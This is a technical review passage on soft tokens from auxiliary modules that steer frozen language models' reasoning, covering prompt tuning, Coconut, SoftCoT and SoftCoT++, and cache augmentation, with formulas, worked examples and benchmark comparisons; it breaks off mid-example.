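# Soft tokens from a small auxiliary model: improving and controlling a frozen language model's reasoning

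## Soft tokens, frozen models and latent reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Its output depends on its input and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers can therefore try to improve a model's reasoning by training it further, which changes the weights (fine-tuning), or by giving it better instructions (prompting). Soft tokens also change the input. A soft token is a vector (a list of numbers) placed where a word's vector would normally go, and it need not correspond to any word.

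In the systems this report covers, an auxiliary module computes a few soft tokens for each question and passes them to a frozen model, which is a language model whose weights never change. The auxiliary module is a second network, often much smaller than the frozen model. Researchers hope to improve or steer a large model's reasoning without the expense of retraining it and without harming its existing abilities. Most experiments have used open models with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters (trainable numbers), far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

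The approach is one branch of research on latent reasoning. Language models mostly reason by generating intermediate steps as text, a "chain of thought", before the answer. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the space of readable symbols with the continuous space of a model's internal vectors. In latent reasoning, the intermediate results stay as vectors.

### From text to a key-value cache

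Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model replaces each token with its row, called the token's embedding. The embedding space is the space of all vectors of the same length as an embedding. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, and the vector that a layer produces at a position is the hidden state of that position at that layer. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state h at the final position by an output matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one, so the next-token probabilities are p = softmax(Wh). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

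Positions exchange information only through attention. From the vector x at a position, a layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each by multiplying x with a learned matrix. In the notation of Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, the result at position t is a weighted sum of values over that position and all earlier ones:

y_t = (1/Z_t) Σ_{s ≤ t} exp(q_t · k_s / √d) v_s

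Here d is the dimension of the vectors, and Z_t makes the weights sum to one. The keys and values at position s depend only on positions up to s, so a program can compute them once, store them for every layer in a key-value cache, and reuse them for each new token.

An earlier position affects later ones only through its keys and values. A soft token produces keys and values in every layer, and later positions attend to them just as they attend to those of a word. A soft token can draw on the question's keys and values only if it comes after the question.

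None of these formulas requires x to be a row of the embedding matrix, so a model will process any vector of the right length. Marro and colleagues found that a model trained only on words can also respond sensibly to vectors between them. They blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and put the blend into a question asking whether the fruit is red. The output of Llama 3 8B moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of bananas grew. The model treated every blend as a fruit, and for the middle of the range it gave the most common color as green, rather than the red of apples or the yellow of bananas.

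### Freezing a model and training something else

Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each trainable number would change the error on an example (the loss), then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The chain rule carries this calculation backward from the output, through every layer, to the input. Freezing a model means not updating its weights, but the calculation still runs through them and gives a gradient for the input vectors.

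A toy model with two-dimensional vectors makes this concrete. Let it add a soft token s to the question's vector x, giving h = x + s, and let it score two answers with fixed vectors: "yes" with (1, 2) and "no" with (2, 0). For the question x = (1, 0) and an empty soft token s = (0, 0), the scores are 1 and 2, so the probability of "yes" is 0.27. Suppose "yes" is correct. With the loss −log p(yes), the gradient for s is

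(1 − 0.27) × [(2, 0) − (1, 2)] = (0.73, −1.46).

One step of size 0.5 against this gradient moves s to (−0.37, 0.73) and leaves the fixed vectors unchanged. The scores become 2.10 and 1.27, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.70.

Now suppose there is a second question, x = (0, 1), whose correct answer is "no". No constant s gives the right answer to both questions, because −s₁ + 2s₂ would have to be above 1 for the first and below −2 for the second. A module that computes s from x can answer both. For example, it can compute s = Ax, where A is a trainable 2 × 2 matrix. Then s depends only on the first column of A for the first question and only on the second column for the second, and columns of (−1, 1) and (1, −1) give the right answer to both. Computing the gradient for A takes one more application of the chain rule. Constant soft tokens work better in a real transformer than in this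 sum, because attention combines the same constant vector differently with each question.

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, did the same thing at full scale, with pictures. They froze a language model of 7 billion parameters and trained an image network to turn each picture into two vectors in the model's embedding space, so that the model would output the picture's caption. The system correctly answered 29.5% of the questions in a visual benchmark it had never trained on. Fine-tuning the language model as well lowered this to 24.0%. They also trained a version with every picture blacked out, so that the image network could supply only a constant. That version still scored 26.2%. Most of the score therefore came from the language model and the constant, and the pictures added about three points. Any claim about computed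 soft tokens needs a control of this kind.

LoRA, a popular parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, also keeps the original weights frozen during training, but it adds small trainable matrices to each layer. *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For inference, the product of these matrices is merged into the weights (θ = θ₀ + BA in the simplified notation of *BaLoRA* (2026)), so the model that runs has different weights from the original.

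### Prompt tuning, pause tokens and Coconut

Soft tokens for frozen language models go back to prompt tuning. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a short series of trainable vectors before the embedded input of T5, a Google language model, and trained only those vectors, with a separate set for each task. For the 11-billion-parameter T5, five vectors contain 20,480 numbers, whereas fine-tuning produces a new copy of all 11 billion parameters for each task. With 100 vectors, prompt tuning matched fine-tuning at that model size on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. It lagged behind fine-tuning on smaller models, which most later work uses.

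Freezing the model also gave some protection against overfitting. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the prompt-tuned model scored 12.5 points higher than the fine-tuned one on questions about textbooks, although it did slightly worse on two of the six unfamiliar datasets. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each learned vector. The words near a given vector often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the words for successive vectors did not together read as an instruction.

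Pause tokens came from a different question, namely whether a model does better if it simply has more positions to compute with. A transformer works with K vectors per layer to produce the token after a text of K tokens. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, appended 10 or 50 copies of one learned dummy token to the input and ignored the output until the last copy. The dummy token carries no information about the question, so any gain must come from the extra computation or the accompanying training. A 1-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks when it was trained with pause tokens in both pretraining and fine-tuning. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, a reading test, but only one point, from 7.5% to 8.5%, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Introducing pause tokens only during fine-tuning brought small, inconsistent gains and lowered the GSM8K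 score. An ordinary model evidently needs training to use extra positions well.

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", fills the extra positions with the model's own hidden states. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the last hidden state at one position back as the input vector for the next. For a question x₁ … x_i, the input sequence becomes e(x₁), …, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, and so on, with no token chosen until the model switches back to text for the answer.

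A model does not do this well without training, so Hao and colleagues changed its weights in stages. They first trained it on ordinary written solutions. At stage k they replaced the first k written steps with k × c latent ones, where c is a fixed number, and trained the model to predict the remaining text. This schedule was essential. On GSM8K, a small GPT-2 model reached 34.1% with the schedule and 14.4% without it. The same model reached 16.5% when trained to answer immediately and 42.9% when trained to write out its steps. Replacing the fed-back states with pause tokens, under the same schedule, gave 24.1%. On ProsQA, a synthetic logic task that requires search, Coconut reached 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%, but pause tokens did about as well as Coconut, at 96.6%.

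Hao and colleagues interpreted the latent steps on ProsQA as a search that keeps several paths open at once. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested this interpretation in *The Illusion of Superposition?* by removing the latent steps from fine-tuned Coconut models of 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one point. The final answer was already the leading candidate before the first latent step, so fine-tuning had apparently taught the models a shortcut from question to answer. Small models trained on latent steps from the beginning did depend on them, and the accuracy of one with two layers fell from 94.5% to 13.8% when the steps were removed. A good score from a system with latent steps is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning happens in those steps.

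### Three meanings of "soft token"

After training, prompt tuning uses the same vectors for every question in a task. In a second line of research, soft tokens are mixtures of token embeddings. At each reasoning step in *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), the model's next input is the average of the token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, Σ p(k) e(k), rather than the embedding of a single token. This needs no training or second network. Zhang and colleagues argued that such a mixture lets a model follow several lines of reasoning in parallel, and they reported average gains of up to 2.48 points on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the mixtures so that they could train models of up to 8 billion parameters on them by reinforcement learning. The trained models did best when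 they used ordinary tokens at inference.

Tests have not supported the claim that Soft Thinking lets a model follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that plain Soft Thinking scored lower on average than ordinary token sampling on all three 32-billion-parameter models they tried, with 72.1% against 78.5% on one of them. Over nearly a million reasoning steps, the models almost always made the same prediction from a mixture as from its most likely token alone. Adding controlled randomness to the mixtures raised the averages slightly above those of ordinary sampling.

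The mixtures may hardly have been mixed, since Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured their composition in one of the same models and found that a single token usually held nearly all the weight. In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) avoided this problem by deliberately blending words with obvious colors, such as blood, grass and sky, in the proportions one half, one quarter and one quarter, and asking for the color. A faithful response would have been 50% red, but the models gave 99.5%. Untrained networks of the same design preserved blends much better than trained ones, and among trained models the larger ones preserved them worst. The smooth transition from apples to bananas in Llama 3 suggests that the abruptness varies with the model and the question.

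Backour also explains why a blend would not last even if the layers preserved it. Let u be the imbalance between two components, with 0 for an even blend and ±1 when only one component is present. In the simplest case, one generation step turns u into tanh(Lu/2), where L measures how differently the two components rank the possible next tokens. Near zero, this multiplies the imbalance by about L/2. A slight imbalance therefore grows until one component dominates if L is above 2, while all blends drift toward the same even mix if L is below 2. L was mostly above 2 in the models Backour measured.

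These results concern averages of word embeddings. They do not transfer directly to the remaining use of the term, which is for vectors that a separate network computes from each question for a frozen model. Such a vector need not lie between words, since training selects it only for its effect on the frozen model's output, but the frozen model must be able to use it. Zhang and colleagues point out that in models above about 7 billion parameters, hidden states and input embeddings usually occupy different spaces, so even a model's own hidden state makes a poor input. Another network's hidden states are even less suitable and may not have the right length. Designers therefore add a projection, a trained map from the separate network's hidden states into the frozen model's embedding space. If the hidden states have 2,048 numbers and the embeddings 4,096, a linear projection is a matrix of about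 8.4 million weights. SoftCoT, which appeared in 2025, uses this design with a small language model in place of the image network.

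## SoftCoT: soft tokens from a small assistant model

*SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model, called the assistant, as the auxiliary module. For each question, the assistant supplies a few soft thought tokens, soft tokens meant to start the reasoning. The frozen model then writes out its steps and answer in ordinary words, so SoftCoT adds to written reasoning rather than replacing it as Coconut does. Model pairs in the experiments included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as its assistant, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Training changes only the projection between the two models, which both stay frozen.

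### From question to answer

The assistant's input has three parts:

x_assist = [I_assist, Q, U₁, …, U_N]

I_assist is a fixed instruction to generate N tokens that would help another language model solve the problem, such as the numbers and operations needed. Q is the question, and U₁ to U_N are placeholders, all copies of a token that carries no information about the question. This is the token for unknown words in the formulas in *SoftCoT* and the end-of-text marker in the Llama prompts.

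The assistant never generates these tokens. It processes the whole input in one forward pass, and the program takes the last-layer hidden states at the placeholders:

h = Assistant(x_assist), t_k = h at position |I_assist| + |Q| + k, for k = 1, …, N

The bars stand for the number of tokens in each part. The placeholders come after the question, so their hidden states can include information from it.

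SoftCoT's assistant computes all N states in parallel. Coconut's latent steps build on one another, so six steps take six passes through the model. In SoftCoT, a placeholder can attend to earlier placeholders' states from the layer below, but never to their final states. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so each soft token results from only 16 sequential rounds of attention, however many soft tokens there are.

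The projection then maps each state into the frozen model's embedding space, and the results go after the question in the frozen model's input:

T_k = W t_k + b

x_LLM = [I_LLM, Q, T₁, …, T_N]

I_LLM is the instruction that tells the frozen model to solve the problem step by step. The frozen model still receives the full question as text. It then generates its reasoning R and its answer A, in that order, one token at a time. Just before the soft tokens, the Llama prompt includes a short passage describing them as hints from a weaker assistant that may be wrong and that the model may ignore. The prompt for the unaided model lacks this passage, so the two prompts differ in wording as well as in the soft tokens.

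Training uses datasets with worked solutions. The loss is the negative log-probability that the frozen model assigns to the tokens r_i of the worked solution and the tokens a_j of the answer:

L(W, b) = −Σ_i log p(r_i | I_LLM, Q, T, r_<i) − Σ_j log p(a_j | I_LLM, Q, T, R, a_<j)

T stands for all N soft tokens, and the subscript "<i" for all tokens before the i-th. The loss has no term for the content of the soft tokens, so any vectors that make the worked solutions more probable will lower it, whether they carry hints about the problem or only induce the dataset's style and answer format.

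The gradient passes backward through the frozen model to the soft tokens and stops at the projection. If g_k is the gradient of the loss with respect to T_k, the gradient for the matrix is

∂L/∂W = Σ_k g_k t_kᵀ

This is the same calculation as for the matrix A in the previous section's toy model, with the assistant's state t_k in place of the question vector. We can split t_k into its average over all questions and a remainder that varies with the question. The projection turns the average into a constant soft token, which prompt tuning could have learned without an assistant. Xu and colleagues did not include a prompt-tuned model among their baselines, so their comparison with the unaided model does not separate the effect of the constant token from the effect of the remainder.

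The projection has about 0.1% as many parameters as the frozen model. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists hidden states of 2,048 numbers for Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, so W has 8.4 million weights, as in the earlier example, and b adds 4,096. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives 8.03 billion parameters for the frozen model. Xu and colleagues trained a separate projection for each task, with ten passes through the training data on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

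All soft tokens share the same W and b, so their number, N, can change after training. In the instructions published with their code, Xu and colleagues set N to 32 during training, which made training more stable, and to 4 during evaluation.

### Why the assistant's states need a projection

The projection has to correct the length of each vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as well as its number of entries. In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states and input embeddings of a single model, Qwen3-1.7B. The last-layer hidden states had an average length of about 45, while the input embeddings had an average length of about 3. The hidden states are thus roughly 14 times too long to serve as inputs.

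The excess length matters because each layer of a Llama or Qwen model rescales a copy of the vector it receives, computes on that copy, and adds the result to the original. If an early layer adds a vector of length 3, it can double or cancel an embedding of length 3, but it changes a vector of length 45 by at most 7%. An oversized input therefore passes through the early layers almost unaltered, and the later layers receive something unlike anything they processed in training.

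Su and colleagues point out that dividing the hidden states by 14 would correct their length but not their direction. They replaced each hidden state with a weighted average of 64 learned vectors, which keeps the result within the range of ordinary embeddings. When they fed back raw hidden states, training broke down within the first pass through the data. They attribute this to combining raw hidden states with their loss, which scores every latent step by the next token it predicts. Coconut also uses raw hidden states, but its training lets the model adapt to them.

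SoftCoT cannot adapt the frozen model, and it has to connect two models that were trained separately. A linear projection can correct the length, direction and dimension of the assistant's states at once, but it cannot add information about the question that those states lack. Because the projection matrix W has only 2,048 columns, its outputs lie in an at most 2,048-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional embedding space.

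### A worked example

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem from GSM8K. John runs 60 miles a week, spread over three days. He runs for three hours on the first day and half as long on each of the other two. How fast does he run? He runs for 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6 hours, so his speed is 10 miles per hour.

The unaided Llama-3.1-8B multiplied the first day's three hours by three, added three hours for the other two days, and got 12 hours, for a speed of 5 miles per hour. With four soft tokens after the question, the same model calculated 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6 hours and answered 10 miles per hour.

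The soft tokens may not have carried the missing step, judging by a third run of the same problem. In that run the assistant wrote its hint as text, producing only the fragments "a", "miles", "week", "days", "3-mile" and "run". The hint contained no calculation, and nothing in the problem is three miles long, but the frozen model still answered 10.

The model also samples its words at random, so its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Llama-3.1-8B solved 79.6% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt and 90.4% when the most common of ten answers was used. This means the model usually solves many of the problems it misses in a single attempt, so running it again with almost any change to the prompt, or with the same prompt, will turn some wrong answers into right ones. Only averages over many problems can show whether soft tokens help.

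### Accuracy against the unaided model

Xu and colleagues used five datasets. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and ASDiv-Aug has 1,038. They made the ASDiv-Aug problems by copying simple word problems and replacing the numbers at random, so that the model could not have memorized the answers. AQuA has 254 multiple-choice algebra questions, and StrategyQA has 458 yes-or-no questions that require combining everyday facts. Date Understanding has 250 questions about calendar dates but no training set, so Xu and colleagues used a projection trained on similar datasets.

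Average accuracy over the five rose from 68.21% to 70.52% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 70.29% to 75.06% with Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the published average is 80.75% without soft tokens and 83.02% with them.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table below gives means over five random seeds, each followed by its standard deviation. The number in parentheses is the gain divided by its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For Llama on GSM8K, the standard error is √((0.81² + 0.42²)/5) = 0.41, so the gain of 1.42 points is 3.5 standard errors.

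| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.6 ± 0.8 → 81.0 ± 0.4 (3.5) | 83.7 ± 0.8 → 85.8 ± 1.8 (2.4) | 91.9 ± 0.4 → 92.5 ± 0.3 (2.8) |
| ASDiv-Aug | 86.8 ± 0.6 → 87.2 ± 0.4 (1.2) | 87.2 ± 0.3 → 88.9 ± 1.0 (3.6) | 91.7 ± 0.3 → 91.8 ± 0.2 (0.9) |
| AQuA | 54.7 ± 2.4 → 56.3 ± 1.7 (1.3) | 64.5 ± 3.3 → 72.4 ± 2.2 (4.5) | 70.0 ± 1.6 → 75.0 ± 2.7 (3.6) |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 ± 3.3 → 69.0 ± 1.2 (2.2) | 49.7 ± 3.2 → 60.6 ± 1.6 (6.9) | 69.9 ± 0.4 → 70.2 ± 0.6 (0.9) |
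| Date Understanding | 54.4 ± 2.4 → 59.0 ± 1.9 (3.4) | 66.4 ± 2.3 → 67.5 ± 2.9 (0.7) | 80.3 ± 2.3 → 85.6 ± 0.6 (4.9) |

With only five runs on each side, a gain of less than about 2.5 standard errors could easily be chance. Seven of the fifteen gains exceed three standard errors. Three more, including two on GSM8K, lie between two and three, and the other five are small enough that they could easily be chance. No dataset has a gain above three standard errors on all three models. Still, all fifteen differences are positive, which would be unlikely if soft tokens had no effect.

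The reported standard deviations understate the true uncertainty. The published evaluation script loads one saved projection and runs it with five seeds, so they reflect randomness in sampling the output but not variation between training runs. Some of the test sets are also small. On AQuA, one question is worth 0.4 points, and Llama's gain is about four questions.

Two datasets account for about four fifths of the gain on Qwen2.5-7B. The larger gain was 11 points on StrategyQA, from a baseline of 49.7%, about what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. The unaided Qwen3-8B scored 69.9% on the same questions. A model that scores no better than chance may lack the relevant facts, or it may fail to commit to an answer in a form the scoring rules recognize. Training on worked solutions and answers could fix the form of the answers without improving the reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest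 instead that soft tokens activate relevant knowledge in areas where the model is weak, but they did not test this.

Part of the gain does not require soft tokens either. A 24-token text hint from the same assistant raised the Llama average to 69.67%, a gain more than half as large as SoftCoT's.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of soft tokens from 1 to 32, using Llama-3.1-8B on ASDiv-Aug. Accuracy was highest with six tokens and exceeded the unaided model's at every number they tried. The text hint needed 24 tokens to reach a similar level, and with too few tokens it did worse than no hint. They concluded that a soft token can convey about four times as much as a word token. The evidence for that ratio is weak, since all the results in this test lie within about 1.5 points of each other and SoftCoT's gain on ASDiv-Aug with this model is within the noise. The test suggests that the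 exact number of soft tokens matters little.

The later *Self-SoftCoT* (Dong, Shan and Li, 2026) removes the assistant and has the frozen model produce its own soft tokens. With two soft tokens, it averaged 74.55% over five benchmarks for Llama-3.1 and 78.42% for Qwen2.5, about 4.0 and 3.4 points above SoftCoT. Dong and colleagues also trained with reinforcement learning and gave each soft token its own projection, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the assistant. It does show that gains of this size do not require a second language model.

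### Majority voting

There is a simpler way to get more out of a frozen model. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times with random sampling, and the most common answer counts. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, then more than half of N attempts (for odd N) are right with probability

Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^{N−k}

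where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of N. For p = 0.6 and N = 11 this gives 0.75, while for p = 0.4 it gives 0.25. Voting thus amplifies whatever tendency the model already has on a question. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, and voting then helps even when p is below 0.5.

For Llama-3.1-8B, voting over ten attempts raised the average on the five datasets from 68.21% to 75.74%, more than three times the gain from SoftCoT. Voting takes far more computation, because the model must generate ten solutions, whereas SoftCoT adds four positions to the input and one pass through a small model.

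SoftCoT and voting work together, but their gains overlap. With ten votes each, SoftCoT averaged 76.88% on Llama, and its lead shrank from 2.31 points to 1.14. On GSM8K, the lead shrank from 1.42 points to 0.27, which is within the noise. Soft tokens evidently improve single attempts partly by making the model's usual answer more reliable, which voting also does. On AQuA, however, the lead grew from 1.65 points to 2.28, which amounts to 4.5 standard errors because voting reduces random variation. On Qwen3-8B, SoftCoT's average lead fell from 2.27 points to 1.57.

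### SoftCoT++

All ten solutions in such a vote start from the same soft tokens, since the assistant's forward pass has no random step. The solutions differ only because the program samples different words. If the soft tokens steer the frozen model toward a mistake, they do so in all ten attempts.

The obvious remedy is to add a little random noise to the soft tokens before each attempt. On GSM8K with ten attempts, this gave 90.58% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 90.63% for ordinary voting, which samples different words from a single set of soft tokens. On Qwen3-8B the figures were 93.10% and 93.18%. Adding noise worked about as well as ordinary voting but no better, perhaps because it only tries soft tokens close to the original ones.

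In SoftCoT++, an extension from 2025, Xu and colleagues vary the assistant's input instead. They use a different special token as the placeholder for each attempt, so the i-th input to the assistant is [I_assist, Q, V^i, …, V^i], where V^i is the i-th special token. Ten tokens give ten sets of hidden states, which the same projection turns into ten soft thoughts, T¹ to T¹⁰. The frozen model writes one solution from each soft thought, and a vote among the ten answers determines the final one.

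To keep the soft thoughts from being nearly identical, training adds a contrastive loss, which penalizes similarity between them:

L_cl = −Σ_k log [ exp(T^k · T^k) / Σ_j exp(T^k · T^j) ]

averaged over the training questions. The fraction compares the product of a soft thought with itself to its products with all of the soft thoughts. Take just two, each of length 1. If they are identical, the fraction is 1/2 and each contributes log 2 = 0.69 to the loss. If they are perpendicular, the fraction is e/(e + 1) = 0.73 and each contributes 0.31.

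The formula has a loophole, because lengthening the vectors also lowers the loss, even if their directions stay the same. Two perpendicular vectors of length 2 contribute only 0.02 each. The ordinary loss on reasoning and answer has to counteract this, since the frozen model must still be able to use the vectors.

The projection also limits how much variety training can create. Every attempt uses the same linear projection W, so the difference between two soft thoughts is W times the difference between the assistant's two sets of states. Training can enlarge existing differences, but if the assistant produced identical states for two placeholder tokens, the resulting soft thoughts would be identical for any W.

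The theoretical case for variety treats the soft thought as one draw from an unknown distribution with variance σ². A set of samples with the right mean but a smaller variance s² describes that distribution poorly. For one-dimensional Gaussian distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch, is

½ (σ²/s² − 1 + log(s²/σ²))

It is 0.81 when s² is a quarter of σ², 0.15 when s² is half of σ², and zero when the two are equal. It rises again once s² exceeds σ², so more variety is better only up to that limit. SoftCoT produces one soft thought per question, which isn't enough to estimate σ² and locate the limit. The argument also assumes that samples from this distribution are useful to the frozen model.

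Ten soft thoughts with one solution each did slightly better than one soft thought with ten solutions. Average accuracy over the five datasets rose from 76.88% to 77.57% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.87% to 85.91% on Qwen3-8B. Two thirds of the gain on Qwen3 came from AQuA, where accuracy rose from 80.63% to 84.09%, or 3.8 standard errors. Llama's gain of 1.34 points on AQuA was also above three standard errors. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by only 0.04 points on both models.

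Almost all of the benefit on GSM8K came from the contrastive loss. Using different placeholder tokens alone improved on ordinary voting by less than 0.1 points, compared with 0.36 points on Llama and 0.46 on Qwen3 for the full method.

Heavier sampling leaves little room for either version to improve accuracy. With 100 solutions per GSM8K problem, ten from each of ten soft thoughts, SoftCoT++ reached 92.71% on Llama. The unaided model reached 92.42% by voting over 100 solutions, a difference of about four problems out of 1,319. On Qwen3-8B, the difference was 15 problems (94.12% against 92.98%).

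### Sampling many latent attempts

Later studies examined the same idea in models that reason entirely in vectors and write only the answer. These models were mostly small, and training had changed their own weights, so the results apply only indirectly to SoftCoT++. They are informative because they separate two questions that a majority vote combines: whether any attempt is right, and whether the right one can be identified.

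*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to vary the latent steps: adding Gaussian noise to each latent vector, and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during each attempt. With both methods, coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right, grew with the number of attempts. The gain depended heavily on the model. On GSM8K, 16 attempts raised coverage from 44.5% to 64.9% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 37.5% to 39.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by another method.

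You et al. also measured how much the attempts differed, using the average angle between their latent vectors. Coverage peaked at moderate diversity, so a loss that pushes soft thoughts apart, like SoftCoT++'s, may push them too far. You et al. describe earlier work on random latent reasoning, including SoftCoT++, as preliminary.

*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that picking out a correct attempt was harder than producing one. Wang and colleagues applied dropout to a Coconut model based on GPT-2, which solved 31.1% of GSM8K problems with a single attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, at least one was right for 44.4% of the problems, but majority voting solved only 32.2%. The 32 attempts contained 3.2 different answers on average, and wrong answers tended to outnumber right ones. Scoring models trained to recognize good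 latent steps reached 33.4% at best. Latent vectors from right and wrong attempts were too similar for the scorers to distinguish reliably.

You and colleagues did somewhat better with a scorer trained to compare competing attempts at the same step. On a GSM8K test with eight attempts per problem, it scored 35.4%, compared with 33.6% for majority voting. When they trained the scorer to judge each step in isolation, closer to Wang and colleagues' approach, it scored 33.5%, no better than majority voting. The training objective thus explains part of the difficulty, but even the better scorer recovered only a small part of what the attempts contained.

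Stronger noise does not help. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, took the best of 32 attempts by a Coconut model and measured how far it raised the log-odds of the correct answer's first token. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the average improvement was 1.09. With a rate of 0.5, the answers shifted much more, but the best attempt was on average 0.87 worse than the attempt without noise. They then froze the model and trained a small module to choose the noise. From the current hidden state c, it computes a mean μ(c) and a spread σ(c) for the change to the next latent vector:

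z = μ(c) + σ(c) ⊙ ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Reinforcement learning rewarded the module for changes that led to correct answers. At larger numbers of attempts, this gave higher coverage than dropout or fixed noise on both models tested, the larger of which had 1 billion parameters. Coverage, however, credits a problem as soon as one attempt is right, so the result leaves the problem of selection untouched.

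SoftCoT++ has an advantage here because the frozen model writes out a full solution from every soft thought, and a scorer trained on text can judge that solution. The published SoftCoT++ results all use majority voting and don't include coverage figures, so they can't show whether varied soft thoughts solve problems that the frozen model would never solve by sampling words, or only change the outcome of some close votes.

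## Cache augmentation: a module trained on ordinary text

SoftCoT's assistant takes the text of the question as input, and its weights stay fixed. In *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation*, Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier and much larger system from Google DeepMind. Its auxiliary module, which they call a coprocessor, takes the frozen model's key-value cache as input. They trained all of the coprocessor's weights on ordinary text rather than worked solutions, so a single coprocessor serves every task.

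The frozen model was Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The coprocessor is a separate network with the same architecture and starts as a full copy of that model, so it is not small. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives the model's size as 2.61 billion parameters, of which 590 million form the embedding matrix. The coprocessor doesn't need that matrix because it neither receives nor produces words, but the other 2.02 billion weights are still about 240 times as many as SoftCoT's projection has.

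### From cache to soft tokens

The frozen model first processes the prompt x and stores its keys k and values v. The coprocessor then receives N_L learned vectors, one for each soft token it will produce. These vectors are the same for every prompt, as in prompt tuning. In each layer they attend to the keys and values that the frozen model stored for that layer, and this is how information about the prompt gets in. The coprocessor's last-layer hidden states are the soft tokens:

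z = f(k, v)

Finally, the frozen model extends the cache by processing z as if it were the embeddings of N_L more words, then generates its answer from it.

Attention compares queries with keys, and the comparison means little unless the matrices that produce them are compatible. The coprocessor starts as a copy of the frozen model, so its matrices are compatible and it can use the model's cache from the beginning of training. The design also needs no separate projection, because the coprocessor's hidden states have 2,304 numbers, as many as the frozen model's embeddings. Training can adjust the coprocessor until its outputs have a suitable length and direction.

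The soft tokens pass through 26 layers of the coprocessor and then the 26 layers of the frozen Gemma-2 2B, which doubles the longest chain of computation between the prompt and the first word of the answer. The coprocessor produces all the soft tokens in one pass, so using 64 instead of 8 does not lengthen the chain further.

### Training at random positions

Liu and colleagues used the dataset on which Google had pretrained Gemma-2 2B, which consists of web documents, code and scientific articles. They cut it into sequences of 2,048 tokens and picked 128 random positions in each. At every chosen position, the coprocessor computed soft tokens from the text so far, and training made the next 16 tokens more probable. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, write out the objective, which in slightly simplified notation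 is to maximize

Σ_{m=1}^{M} Σ_{j=1}^{N_A} log p(x_{t_m+j} | x_1, …, x_{t_m}, z^{(m)}, x_{t_m+1}, …, x_{t_m+j−1})

Here t_m is the m-th chosen position, z^{(m)} stands for the soft tokens computed there, M is 128 and N_A is 16. When the frozen model predicts the j-th token after the soft tokens, its input includes the true preceding tokens rather than its own earlier predictions. Each sequence yields 128 × 16 = 2,048 predictions, which equals its length in tokens.

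Because soft tokens are continuous, the gradient can flow back through the frozen model and the soft tokens into the coprocessor. Earlier systems such as Quiet-STaR had a model write short thoughts as text in the middle of a document. Those systems needed reinforcement learning because choosing a word is a discrete step that blocks the gradient.

Liu and colleagues appended all the soft tokens to the original sequence, with each group followed by a copy of the text to predict. This avoids running the frozen model separately for each of the 128 positions, which would be slow. An attention mask, a table of which positions may attend to which, stops the groups from attending to each other.

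Take the sequence "a b c d e f", with insertion points after b and d, one soft token at each point, and two letters to predict. The extended input is

a b c d e f b′ c* d′ e*

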